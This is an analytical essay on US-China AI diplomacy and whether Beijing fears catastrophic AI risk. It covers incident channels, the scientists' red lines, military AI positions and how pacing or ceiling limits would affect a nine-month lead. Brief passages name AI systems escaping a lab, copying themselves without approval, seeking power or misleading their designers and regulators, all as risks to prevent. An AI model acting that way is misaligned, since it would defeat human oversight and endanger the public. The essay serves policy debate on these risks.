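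Trump's own remarks also make it hard to know what he meant by guardrails. During the talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Guardrails without regulation could be little more than an exchange of advice. That would fit Bessent's promise, nine days before the meeting, to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

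In Geneva in 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions. By September 2026 the roles had almost reversed. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards in the White House while Trump resisted them. Asking for limits is easy when the other side is sure to refuse, so Xi's call is weaker evidence of concern than it would have been if Trump had been ready to accept.

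Xi's handling of chips is more informative. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If Beijing talked about safety mainly to get the controls loosened, Xi had an obvious opportunity to link the two subjects or put off the AI talks. In Xinhua's summary of his remarks, he instead asks for cooperation on AI and does not mention chips. The omission is evidence against the view that Beijing's concern is only a bargaining tool, but it is weak evidence, because Xi may have complained in private and both leaders wanted the meeting to look friendly.

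### What an incident channel is worth

Neither government has explained what would count as an AI incident or what it would tell the other. Wang Yi stressed the joint prevention of misuse and abuse when he described the September summit, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A Chinese official who took that as the channel's purpose might report a criminal group using AI to attack banks, but not a Chinese model that had escaped from its lab, which would be much more embarrassing to report and much more useful for the Americans to know about.

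In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, and cite the two militaries' long-running talks on safety at sea as evidence that such arrangements can last. Those talks have also had long interruptions. China cancelled a round in August 2022 to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon six months later, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

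Beijing has thus treated contact in a crisis partly as a favour it can withdraw. If its leaders thought an escaped AI system could threaten China within hours, they would have a strong reason to keep this channel open whatever happened over Taiwan, though no such emergency has yet tested whether they would.

Who attends will matter too. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials, which the Geneva talks lacked, and to keep export controls off the agenda. Excluding export controls would make the talks more productive for Americans but remove the subject China cared most about in 2024.

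### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on far more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and, at later meetings, Geoffrey Hinton. Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, have taken part from China. Participants in the Ditchley meeting asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

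Their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known statement. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao were among those who signed five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
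- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious losses.
- None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The other limits depend on the last of these, because no one could check them if a system could hide its abilities. In Venice that September, the group proposed that developers give regulators strong evidence that models above certain thresholds are safe before deploying them, and that countries prepare together for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton, Yao and others called for red lines that countries could verify.

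These statements are much closer to what the advocates want than anything the Chinese government has written. But it is hard to know whom the signatories represent, because the organisers invited people who were worried about catastrophe. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in other unofficial exchanges, reports that Chinese policymakers and business people there talked mainly about chip restrictions, registration rules, content and copyright, while the Americans talked about loss of control. The dialogues are therefore good evidence that some eminent Chinese scientists are afraid, but poor evidence of what policymakers think.

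Chinese companies have not treated the first red line as a reason for caution. In November 2026 Z.ai said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement a very plain idea, according to jacquesthibs. Neither remark describes a breach, since people could approve every step. But the companies are working towards the ability that the scientists thought most needed permission, and no Chinese agency has announced a rule about who must give that permission.

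### Whether leaders listen to Yao, Xue and Zeng

Beijing could be taking advice from these scientists, using them as unofficial spokesmen, or letting them speak because they make China look responsible abroad. The three men are not in the same position, and the evidence is strongest for Xue.

Xue, a scholar of public policy, has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019, according to ChinaTalk. He also chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. Xi's 2025 call for early warning and emergency response has two possible sources, AI safety and emergency management. Xue works on both, and could easily have applied emergency management procedures to AI. If so, the advice may have reached Xi as a familiar administrative problem, without the worry about extinction that some of Xue's co-signatories have.

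The phrase "public good" followed a similar path. ChinaTalk traces it from a report with Xue as lead author to the Venice statement, and then to an Oxford paper co-written by close collaborators of his. When Xi used it in April 2025, it no longer referred to safety. The scholars seem to have had enough access for the phrase to reach Xi but too little influence to preserve its meaning. However, Xi's drafters may never have read Xue's work, since Chinese diplomats have used "public goods" for years to describe what China offers the world.

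Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. The best evidence of his standing with Xi is a letter Xi sent him in June 2024. In it, Xi praised his two decades of teaching and urged him to train more scientists. Xi did not mention AI's dangers, though Western commentators have cited the letter as a sign that he listens to people who fear AI. The letter shows that Yao's warnings have not lost him Xi's favour, as they could have in China's political system, but it does not show that Xi agrees with them or has read them.

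Zeng gives the starkest warnings and has the least visible access to the top leaders. He is not an outsider, since he belongs to Xue's committee, but he clearly does not speak for the government. Beijing evidently lets him call for a halt to superintelligence, although its foreign ministry has dismissed even a slowdown. Beijing loses little by allowing this, and foreign audiences get the impression that China takes the risk seriously.

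Ideas like the scientists' have also appeared in Chinese, which suggests that the scientists don't serve only foreign audiences. The first AI Safety Governance Framework came out six months after the Beijing meeting, and its warnings overlap with the red lines. The drafters could have taken these ideas from Western papers, since researchers everywhere were discussing them. But they warned of much the same dangers in a Chinese-language document for Chinese companies, which is stronger evidence of influence than a shared slogan. The scientists seem to influence the people who write technical guidance more than the people who decide how fast China should build AI.

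### An association without inspectors

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It was a chance to give the scientists an official role. Xue and Yao are among the experts behind it, and its members include Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and the state think tank CAICT. It serves as China's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

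The British institute employs its own researchers to test frontier models, whereas the Chinese association is a network of existing organisations. ChinaTalk described it in 2025 as mostly a "talk shop" for dealing with foreigners. The association also has a domestic role, having taken over Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments in July 2025, but it has no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

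Hawks can argue that China created it because other countries had such a body. A network is also a sensible way to start when the expertise is spread over several universities and labs. Some of the members can do serious tests, but they lack authority. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries, since companies and universities understand frontier AI best while governments make the decisions. Beijing could narrow the gap without a new institution by sending the researchers who test models at Shanghai AI Lab to its talks with Washington. That would also address the American complaint about Geneva.

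## China's positions on military AI

Restraint in military AI directly reduces a country's military power, because an army that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war to one that keeps it. Both camps therefore look closely at what China says and does about autonomous weapons, AI in command and AI in nuclear forces. If Beijing gave up real military power because it feared losing control of AI, hawks would find it hard to dismiss that fear as rhetoric.

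For the same reason, a lack of restraint is much weaker evidence than restraint. In an invented example, a government frightened of AI has only a 10% chance of giving up an important autonomous weapon, because its rivals might not follow, and an unconcerned government has a 1% chance. An observer who started with a 40% estimate that Beijing was frightened would raise it to about 87% if China gave up such a weapon, but would lower it only to about 38% if China kept one.

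| Date | Occasion | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Supported a ban on using a narrow class of weapons | Opposed negotiating a treaty |
| February 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed it |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Voted in favour |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | Did not endorse the blueprint | Endorsed it |
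| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting | Affirmed human control over nuclear use | Affirmed the same |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | Did not endorse the declaration | Did not endorse it |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting | Published a general call for human control of AI | Announced an understanding on military decisions |

### A ban on weapons that few armies want

At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its diplomats listed five characteristics that define such a weapon:

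- It is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

A weapon must meet all five criteria to fall under the proposed ban. A drone that picks its own targets would be exempt if its operator can recall it or if its software stays fixed. China also wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, which would have left it free to develop them. In 2022, it described a separate class of "acceptable" weapons, which could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time.

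Hawks conclude that China wrote the definition to protect its own programmes while looking more principled than the United States. They are probably right that China would have given up almost nothing under its offer, since few commanders want a weapon that they cannot recall and that might attack their own troops. The list of traits in the definition is slightly better evidence that Chinese officials believed AI could escape human control. Six years before the first AI Safety Governance Framework, Chinese diplomats described a machine that nobody can stop and that learns beyond human expectations.

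The United States proposed no ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, arguing that the existing laws of war were enough. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before the Pentagon develops or fields them. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published no comparable rule. Outsiders therefore know more about how the Americans make these decisions, but that doesn't show that the Americans are more restrained.

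In a position paper on military AI submitted in December 2021, China asked countries, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also said that weapons should stay under human control and that people should remain responsible for their use. Chinese diplomats have kept to this position. According to The Straits Times, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the UN, urged governments in September 2026 to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Neither the paper nor Sun's appeal committed China to giving up any particular weapon.

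### Summits and votes

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, China and the United States were among about 60 countries that endorsed a general call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more practical "blueprint". China attended but did not endorse it.

Hawks can see a pattern, because China had also declined to sign the more specific statement at the civilian AI summit in Seoul four months earlier. But at the third military summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States was not one of them. If refusing to sign shows indifference to the danger, the United States could now be accused of it too.

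China's voting record at the UN is similar. In December 2023, 152 countries, including the United States, voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. By November 2025 the Trump administration was voting against such resolutions. A later resolution had wider support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

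Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so China at least did not block the text.

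In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the members to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The members agreed only to develop regulations by 2028, and Russia's opposition weakened that commitment, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's report under the same headline also blames the United States, and adds that the agreement left open whether any rules would be legally binding.

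Neither outlet singles out China as an obstacle. China may sincerely support limits, or it may be content to let Russia and the United States object, since their objections would protect China's weapons without China having to antagonize the many developing countries that want a treaty. Observers would learn more from a vote in which China alone could block a binding rule.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

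When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Cooperation advocates value the nuclear statement because the two leaders named a specific decision they would not leave to a machine.

This limit was arguably a significant concession by China. A country that fears losing its missiles or its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that purpose. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found military researchers worried that American AI could help to locate and strike China's nuclear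 forces.

However, Xi would hardly want a machine that could start a nuclear war without him. The Party's top leaders keep tight control of its nuclear weapons, and automatic launch would take away some of that control. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The commitment therefore required nothing new of Washington, and Beijing probably did not intend to use the option it gave up.

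The wording also covers only the decision to fire, which leaves room for AI systems that detect an incoming attack, identify targets or recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to judge an AI system's warning would be formally in control, but might have little choice except to believe it.

Some Chinese and American security experts, whose dialogue helps to inform official talks, want the two governments to go further. They worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyberattack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Keeping a human in control of nuclear launches would not solve this problem, because that person could be misled.

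Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may have more potential in the nuclear domain than elsewhere. That is plausible, partly because neither side wants to lose control of its own nuclear weapons. A promise not to do something neither side wants to do can still be useful if each was unsure of the other's plans, but it is a poor test of whether Beijing would accept limits on something it does want to do.

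### What Bessent announced in November 2026

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI means "super intelligence"). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

These two phrases set very different limits. Requiring a human to take part in every decision would bar a drone from choosing which truck to attack, but a rule that covers only major actions would allow it. The first version would restrict weapons that both countries are developing, while the second might restrict little more than the nuclear statement does. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement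 would work.

Beijing's public accounts do not settle the matter. The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions. A week later, a reporter referred to the summit when asking whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. The spokesman promised to carry out the leaders' consensus but did not mention AI in his answer, according to the Ministry of National Defense's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). He also described talks on safety at sea and in the air that the two militaries had held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

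Both governments published the narrow nuclear statement. The November 2026 understanding may be broad, but the evidence for it is an account by an American official who does not run the armed forces. If Beijing confirmed the stricter version and changed its weapons programmes to match, that would be better evidence of restraint than anything else in the military record.

### The army's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

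The PLA expects AI to transform war. It uses the term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) for combat in which AI helps find targets, plan operations and direct large numbers of unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

On 6 November 2026, less than two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, a military spokesman confirmed that the Attack-21 stealth drone had taken off from and landed on the warship *Sichuan* for the first time. China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月上旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) records him calling this an important result in building new kinds of combat forces. The Attack-21 shows how little China's stated principles restrict, but it does not show that China has broken them, because a stealth drone may still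 have a human operator who approves each attack.

American plans look similar. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and justified it by the size of China's forces. In early 2026 it demanded that the military be allowed to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Hawks who cite China's drones as proof that Beijing does not fear AI would have to conclude the same about Washington. A simpler explanation is that each government is building these weapons because it expects the other to.

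### Commanders who distrust machines

Chinese military writers often insist that AI must not replace commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The number of articles explicitly stating that human commanders have the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

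Much of this increase came from the newspaper publishing more about AI. Its articles on AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the share defending the commander's authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Still, the army kept the principle as it became more enthusiastic about the technology. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the army's commitment, not its sincerity, since the newspaper prints nothing without authorisation.

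The newspaper argues that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim finds this argument surprisingly professional, given how political the PLA is. If Tegmark is right that the Party fears losing power to AI, we would expect a more political argument, such as that a machine with authority over troops threatens the Party's command of the army. The newspaper doesn't argue this, but that is only weak evidence against Tegmark, because a military newspaper would be reluctant to suggest that the Party could lose control of its forces.

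Lim also thinks Xi's own actions are undermining the principle. By January 2026 Xi had removed five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. Lim reads both the purges and the army's turn to AI as responses to Xi's doubts about his commanders' competence. If so, Xi might come to rely on machines more than his army's newspaper recommends. But the two trends could easily have separate causes, since the PLA was already pursuing AI before Xi removed these officers.

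Other Chinese military writers worry about whether the technology works. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found defence experts concerned about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that soldiers could not understand or trust. Some earlier predictions were bolder. In 2016 Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College wrote that the battlefield would reach a "singularity", after which combat would move too fast for people and they would have to leave many decisions to machines.

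Cooperation advocates can cite the worried writers as evidence that the PLA takes loss of control seriously, but most of the military concerns are about whether weapons will work as intended. Every army wants weapons that obey, and American officers share these concerns. An officer who fears that a drone will misidentify a target usually wants better data and more testing, and may then trust the improved drone with more tasks. Someone who fears that a highly capable AI system will deceive its makers might not want anyone to build it.

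Escalation is the main exception, because a malfunction could itself lead to catastrophe. If an AI system misclassified an exercise as an attack and two nuclear powers went to war, millions could die even without superintelligence. Qing Yuan lists this danger in the *Qiushi* essay and adds that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that international law does not settle who is guilty of a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. Yet Qing Yuan proposes only "long-term dialogue" (in translation) on limiting such weapons, which would let both armies keep building them while they talked.

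## Whether calls for restraint are a trailing power's strategy

Hawks can argue that a Chinese call for restraint is no evidence of whether China's leaders are afraid, because China's best models trail America's and China would gain from anything that slowed the leader. Similarly, an army with few drones has a reason to support a ban on drones, whatever it thinks of the ethics. American critics made much the same argument about disarmament proposals the Soviet Union made when it was behind in weapons.

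In May 2026 Geopolitechs collected several estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI. Amodei put Chinese frontier systems six to twelve months behind Claude Mythos, a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months. Nine months is a reasonable working figure. But whether China would gain from a limit depends on how the two governments design it.

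### What different limits do to a nine-month lead

Suppose that, without limits, both countries would advance at the same pace. The table shows where each would stand after 18 months, measured in months of progress from China's present level.

| Limit | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Freeze at present levels | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both countries at half speed | 18 | 9 | 9 |
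| Common ceiling at 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Twelve-month pause for the United States only | 15 | 18 | −3 |

A freeze in both countries preserves the American lead however long the freeze lasts. Under a common ceiling set six months above the best American model, American labs reach the ceiling after six months and have to wait, and Chinese labs erase the lead by reaching it nine months later. If only the United States pauses, for a year, China draws level after nine months and is three months ahead when American labs resume.

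If all labs slowed to half speed, Chinese labs would need 18 months to cover what is now a nine-month gap, so a common speed limit would make the American lead last longer.

The word "freeze" is also ambiguous. If it means that nobody may build anything better than today's best model, it sets a ceiling at the American level, and China could spend the next nine months catching up.

These results depend on the two countries advancing equally fast. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the leader may be pulling away, and even a strict freeze would help China by stopping the gap from growing. The effect of a ceiling also depends on its height. If it were set two years of progress above the best American model, the United States would keep its whole lead for those two years and might have time to use it.

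### Building chips during a pause

A freeze on models would also give China time to work on chip production, its biggest weakness. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the most powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for banning all sales of advanced AI chips to China, puts Chinese chips at least one generation behind.

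A three-year freeze on training would delay that AI by three years while Chinese chipmakers kept working. The American lead in models would still be nine months when the freeze ended, but Chinese labs might then advance much faster than they can today. American chipmakers would improve too, but a shortage of chips constrains Chinese labs more, so China would probably gain more from the extra time.

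The two governments could prevent this by also limiting new data centres or chip factories. But China would then have to accept its present disadvantage in hardware as well as in models, so it would have much less reason to sign.

### What a tactical government would want

A Chinese government that cared only about catching up should welcome a common ceiling, encourage the United States to slow down alone, and resist freezes and speed limits. It might accept a freeze or speed limit if it expected to fall further behind otherwise, or a freeze that left it free to build chips. A frightened government would also prefer a ceiling, but it should accept some limits that left it behind, because they would lower the risk of disaster. China's reaction to a freeze would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its reaction to a ceiling, which either kind of government would favor. That evidence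 would still be imperfect, because a frightened government might refuse a freeze that it expected the United States to break.

Beijing has not behaved much like either government. If it were using restraint to catch up, it would presumably propose limits that held the leader back, but it has not publicly proposed a common limit on AI capabilities. Its officials have asked for human control, safety testing and equal access to technology. The *Qiushi* essay calls for red lines without specifying where they should be. Andrew Yao and other scientists, not the government, proposed the red lines that would restrict self-improving AI.

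The trailing-power argument therefore casts doubt on proposals that Beijing has mostly not made. This does little to help cooperation advocates' case, because a trailing country that feared catastrophe would have even more reason to propose a ceiling. Chinese leaders may have held back because they think the danger is remote, expect Washington to refuse, or dislike the inspections that a ceiling would need. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations of models would become a way to spy on Chinese companies.

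### What Beijing rejected in September 2026

When Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him within days. Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting model training" and would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His global step therefore resembles the half-speed row of the table, with chip controls added. The step before it, in which companies in democracies slow down together, is closer to the American-only pause and would help China while it lasted.

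Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If democracies slowed down alone, they could not gain that much time without losing most or all of their lead, so the delay would require China's help. This gives Beijing more bargaining power than his essay suggests.

On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied in three sentences that AI matters to all humanity, that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development", and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September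 14, 2026*, 2026).

Guo did not say whether China would slow down. It is also unclear whether "fear-mongering" referred to fear of AI or fear of China, since the reporter had asked about both. The next words, "confrontation and vicious competition", fit fear of China slightly better. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. This is a fair description of Trump, who wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, but Guo had not rejected a slowdown on Xi's behalf.

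The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, was much more direct two days later. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down". Trade researcher Li Yong called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. The article also objected to Amodei's requests for tighter chip controls and for action against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. Some coverage said Beijing had called the plan a "Cold War script", but that phrase appears in neither Guo's answer nor Qi's article.

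Beijing could have been rejecting slower AI development itself, terms set by American companies, or a permanent place behind the United States. The Global Times article is mainly about the last. It is weaker evidence than a ministry statement, and Qi's experts work on telecoms and trade, not AI safety. But their complaint is accurate in one respect, because Amodei did say he wanted to keep the American lead.

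Beijing may also have objected to American companies setting the terms. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China does not need American permission "to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments". Chen is an outside analyst, but his view fits China's long-standing complaints about rules that others write for it.

The evidence that Beijing rejected slowing down itself is the weakest. On the weekend when Amodei's essay appeared, Xi was at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, where he proposed an open-source AI initiative and said China would take the lead in building a shared community for it. A government preparing its partners for a slowdown would not be expected to do this. But sharing existing models is different from training more powerful ones, and nobody had offered Xi a slowdown that did not also keep China behind.

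The American government had not offered him one of any kind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and Bessent said it was important to stay ahead.

The September response should therefore change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose the probability of rejecting this proposal was 0.8 for a frightened government and 0.98 for a purely tactical one (both figures are invented). An observer who had put the chance that Beijing was frightened at 40% would lower it to about 35%. If Beijing rejected a common ceiling that came without chip controls, the advocates' case would suffer far more, because both kinds of government should want such a ceiling.

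Beijing accepted an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents later that month, but this is not a good test either, because neither measure changes which country is ahead. The minimum agreement that Amodei suggested, under which neither country would use AI to develop biological weapons, would also leave the ranking unchanged. Such agreements could be very useful, and they are easier to reach because they don't affect the race, but a government that cared only about catching up could sign them too.

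### Chinese suspicion of American proposals

Some Chinese commentators argue, according to Geopolitechs, that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead".

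The history of arms control adds to the suspicion. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which the American columnist mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans tend to cite arms control as an example of rivals avoiding disaster together, but a Chinese official may remember that the Soviet Union later collapsed.

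Some Americans share the doubt about motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf's main concern is whether the industry should regulate itself, but a company with the best models would benefit commercially if its competitors had to slow down too.

Recent events do not fit the supposed pattern in American behaviour very well. The Geneva talks took place before DeepSeek showed how close Chinese labs were, and the Trump administration showed little interest in safety talks for over a year after R1 made the American lead look much smaller. Its renewed interest in spring 2026 does fit, because by then Americans thought the gap was a matter of months. But Mythos's hacking ability would have worried Washington whatever the size of the lead.

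Sincere fear and self-interest can also lead to the same request. Geopolitechs points out that if Washington made American labs submit their strongest models for review before release, Chinese labs would catch up faster, so Washington would want China to adopt similar reviews. Washington would want this even if its own reviews were purely for safety.

Qi's article has a different weakness. It presents the companies' wish to slow down and the officials' refusal to do so as two forms of the same effort to contain China, so no American position on the speed of AI development could count as evidence of anything else.

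The Chinese argument is otherwise as good as the hawks'. An American company that didn't fear an AI catastrophe would still want a limit on the pace of development that kept its rivals behind, just as a Chinese government that didn't fear one would want a cap on capabilities that let it catch up. Anyone who disregards a Chinese proposal because it would suit a trailing country has to disregard Amodei's because it would suit a leading one. Self-interest makes both proposals poor evidence of fear, but it doesn't make them bad, since a limit that favors one country may also prevent a catastrophe.

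The parts of a proposal that go against its author's interests are better evidence that the author fears AI risk. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', whether or not its competitors did the same, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work. He also proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would restrict his own company and, unless China adopted similar limits, would help Chinese labs catch up. Both steps are stronger evidence of fear than his plan for global pacing. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a comparable limit on training its most powerful models.

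### Whether China would accept second place

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to back a mutual deal with the threat of trade measures. If they are right, the two countries cannot negotiate a lasting freeze or speed limit on equal terms, however much Xi fears catastrophic AI risk.

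China has accepted a limit of roughly this kind before. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. The treaty would have frozen a large American advantage in experience and data. But China hurried to finish a series of tests before signing, and neither country has ratified the treaty. After the United States asked China to join talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, a Chinese official said in 2020 that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

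The difference may be that China could stop testing and still deter an attack, whereas a limit on its arsenal would have made its inferiority in weapons permanent. The same reasoning could apply to AI. With today's AI, being nine months behind means having weaker hacking tools and less capable software agents, which is unpleasant but probably tolerable. If both countries were close to superintelligence, the same gap might leave China unable to defend itself. Salib and Goldstein's claim is therefore more convincing for a later freeze, when AI is more dangerous, than for a freeze now.

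A ceiling on capabilities would avoid the problem for China but create one for the United States. In November Amodei still wanted to hold "the line on export controls" and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If Beijing will reject any agreement that keeps it second and Washington any that gives up its lead, they can agree on a ceiling only if at least one of them becomes frightened enough to care less about its rank.

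## What Soviet arms control suggests about Chinese intentions

In arguments about AI, hawks cite the Soviet Union as proof that a communist government will agree to a limit and then break it, while cooperation advocates cite it as proof that rivals can limit dangerous technology without trusting each other. The Soviet record supports both claims, because Moscow behaved very differently under different agreements.

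In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China wants limits on AI partly because it "intends to cheat". They expect the rule of law to hold American companies to a treaty while the Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. They see "the same dynamic" in nuclear arms control, where they say the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had an "extremely poor track record of compliance". Their evidence about Beijing's intentions is mostly such comparisons and complaints about China's record on trade agreements.

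In a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that the US-Soviet nuclear cuts of the 1980s worked. He thinks they were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could overpower the other by secretly building more. He doesn't expect limits on AI to be stable in this way, because he thinks even a short lead in AI could be decisive.

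On the other side, MIRI's Aaron Scher listed several treaties as precedents in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* and said that "we know how to do arms control". But he warned against concluding that a treaty on superintelligence would be routine. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assumes that Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips. It would begin with small confidence-building steps, as past arms control did.

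*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the Cold War system for managing nuclear weapons "remarkably successful" because few countries acquired them and no nuclear powers fought each other directly. But that system included NATO, spying and export controls as well as treaties, so its success is only partial evidence that treaties work.

### Two plans for the atomic bomb, 1946

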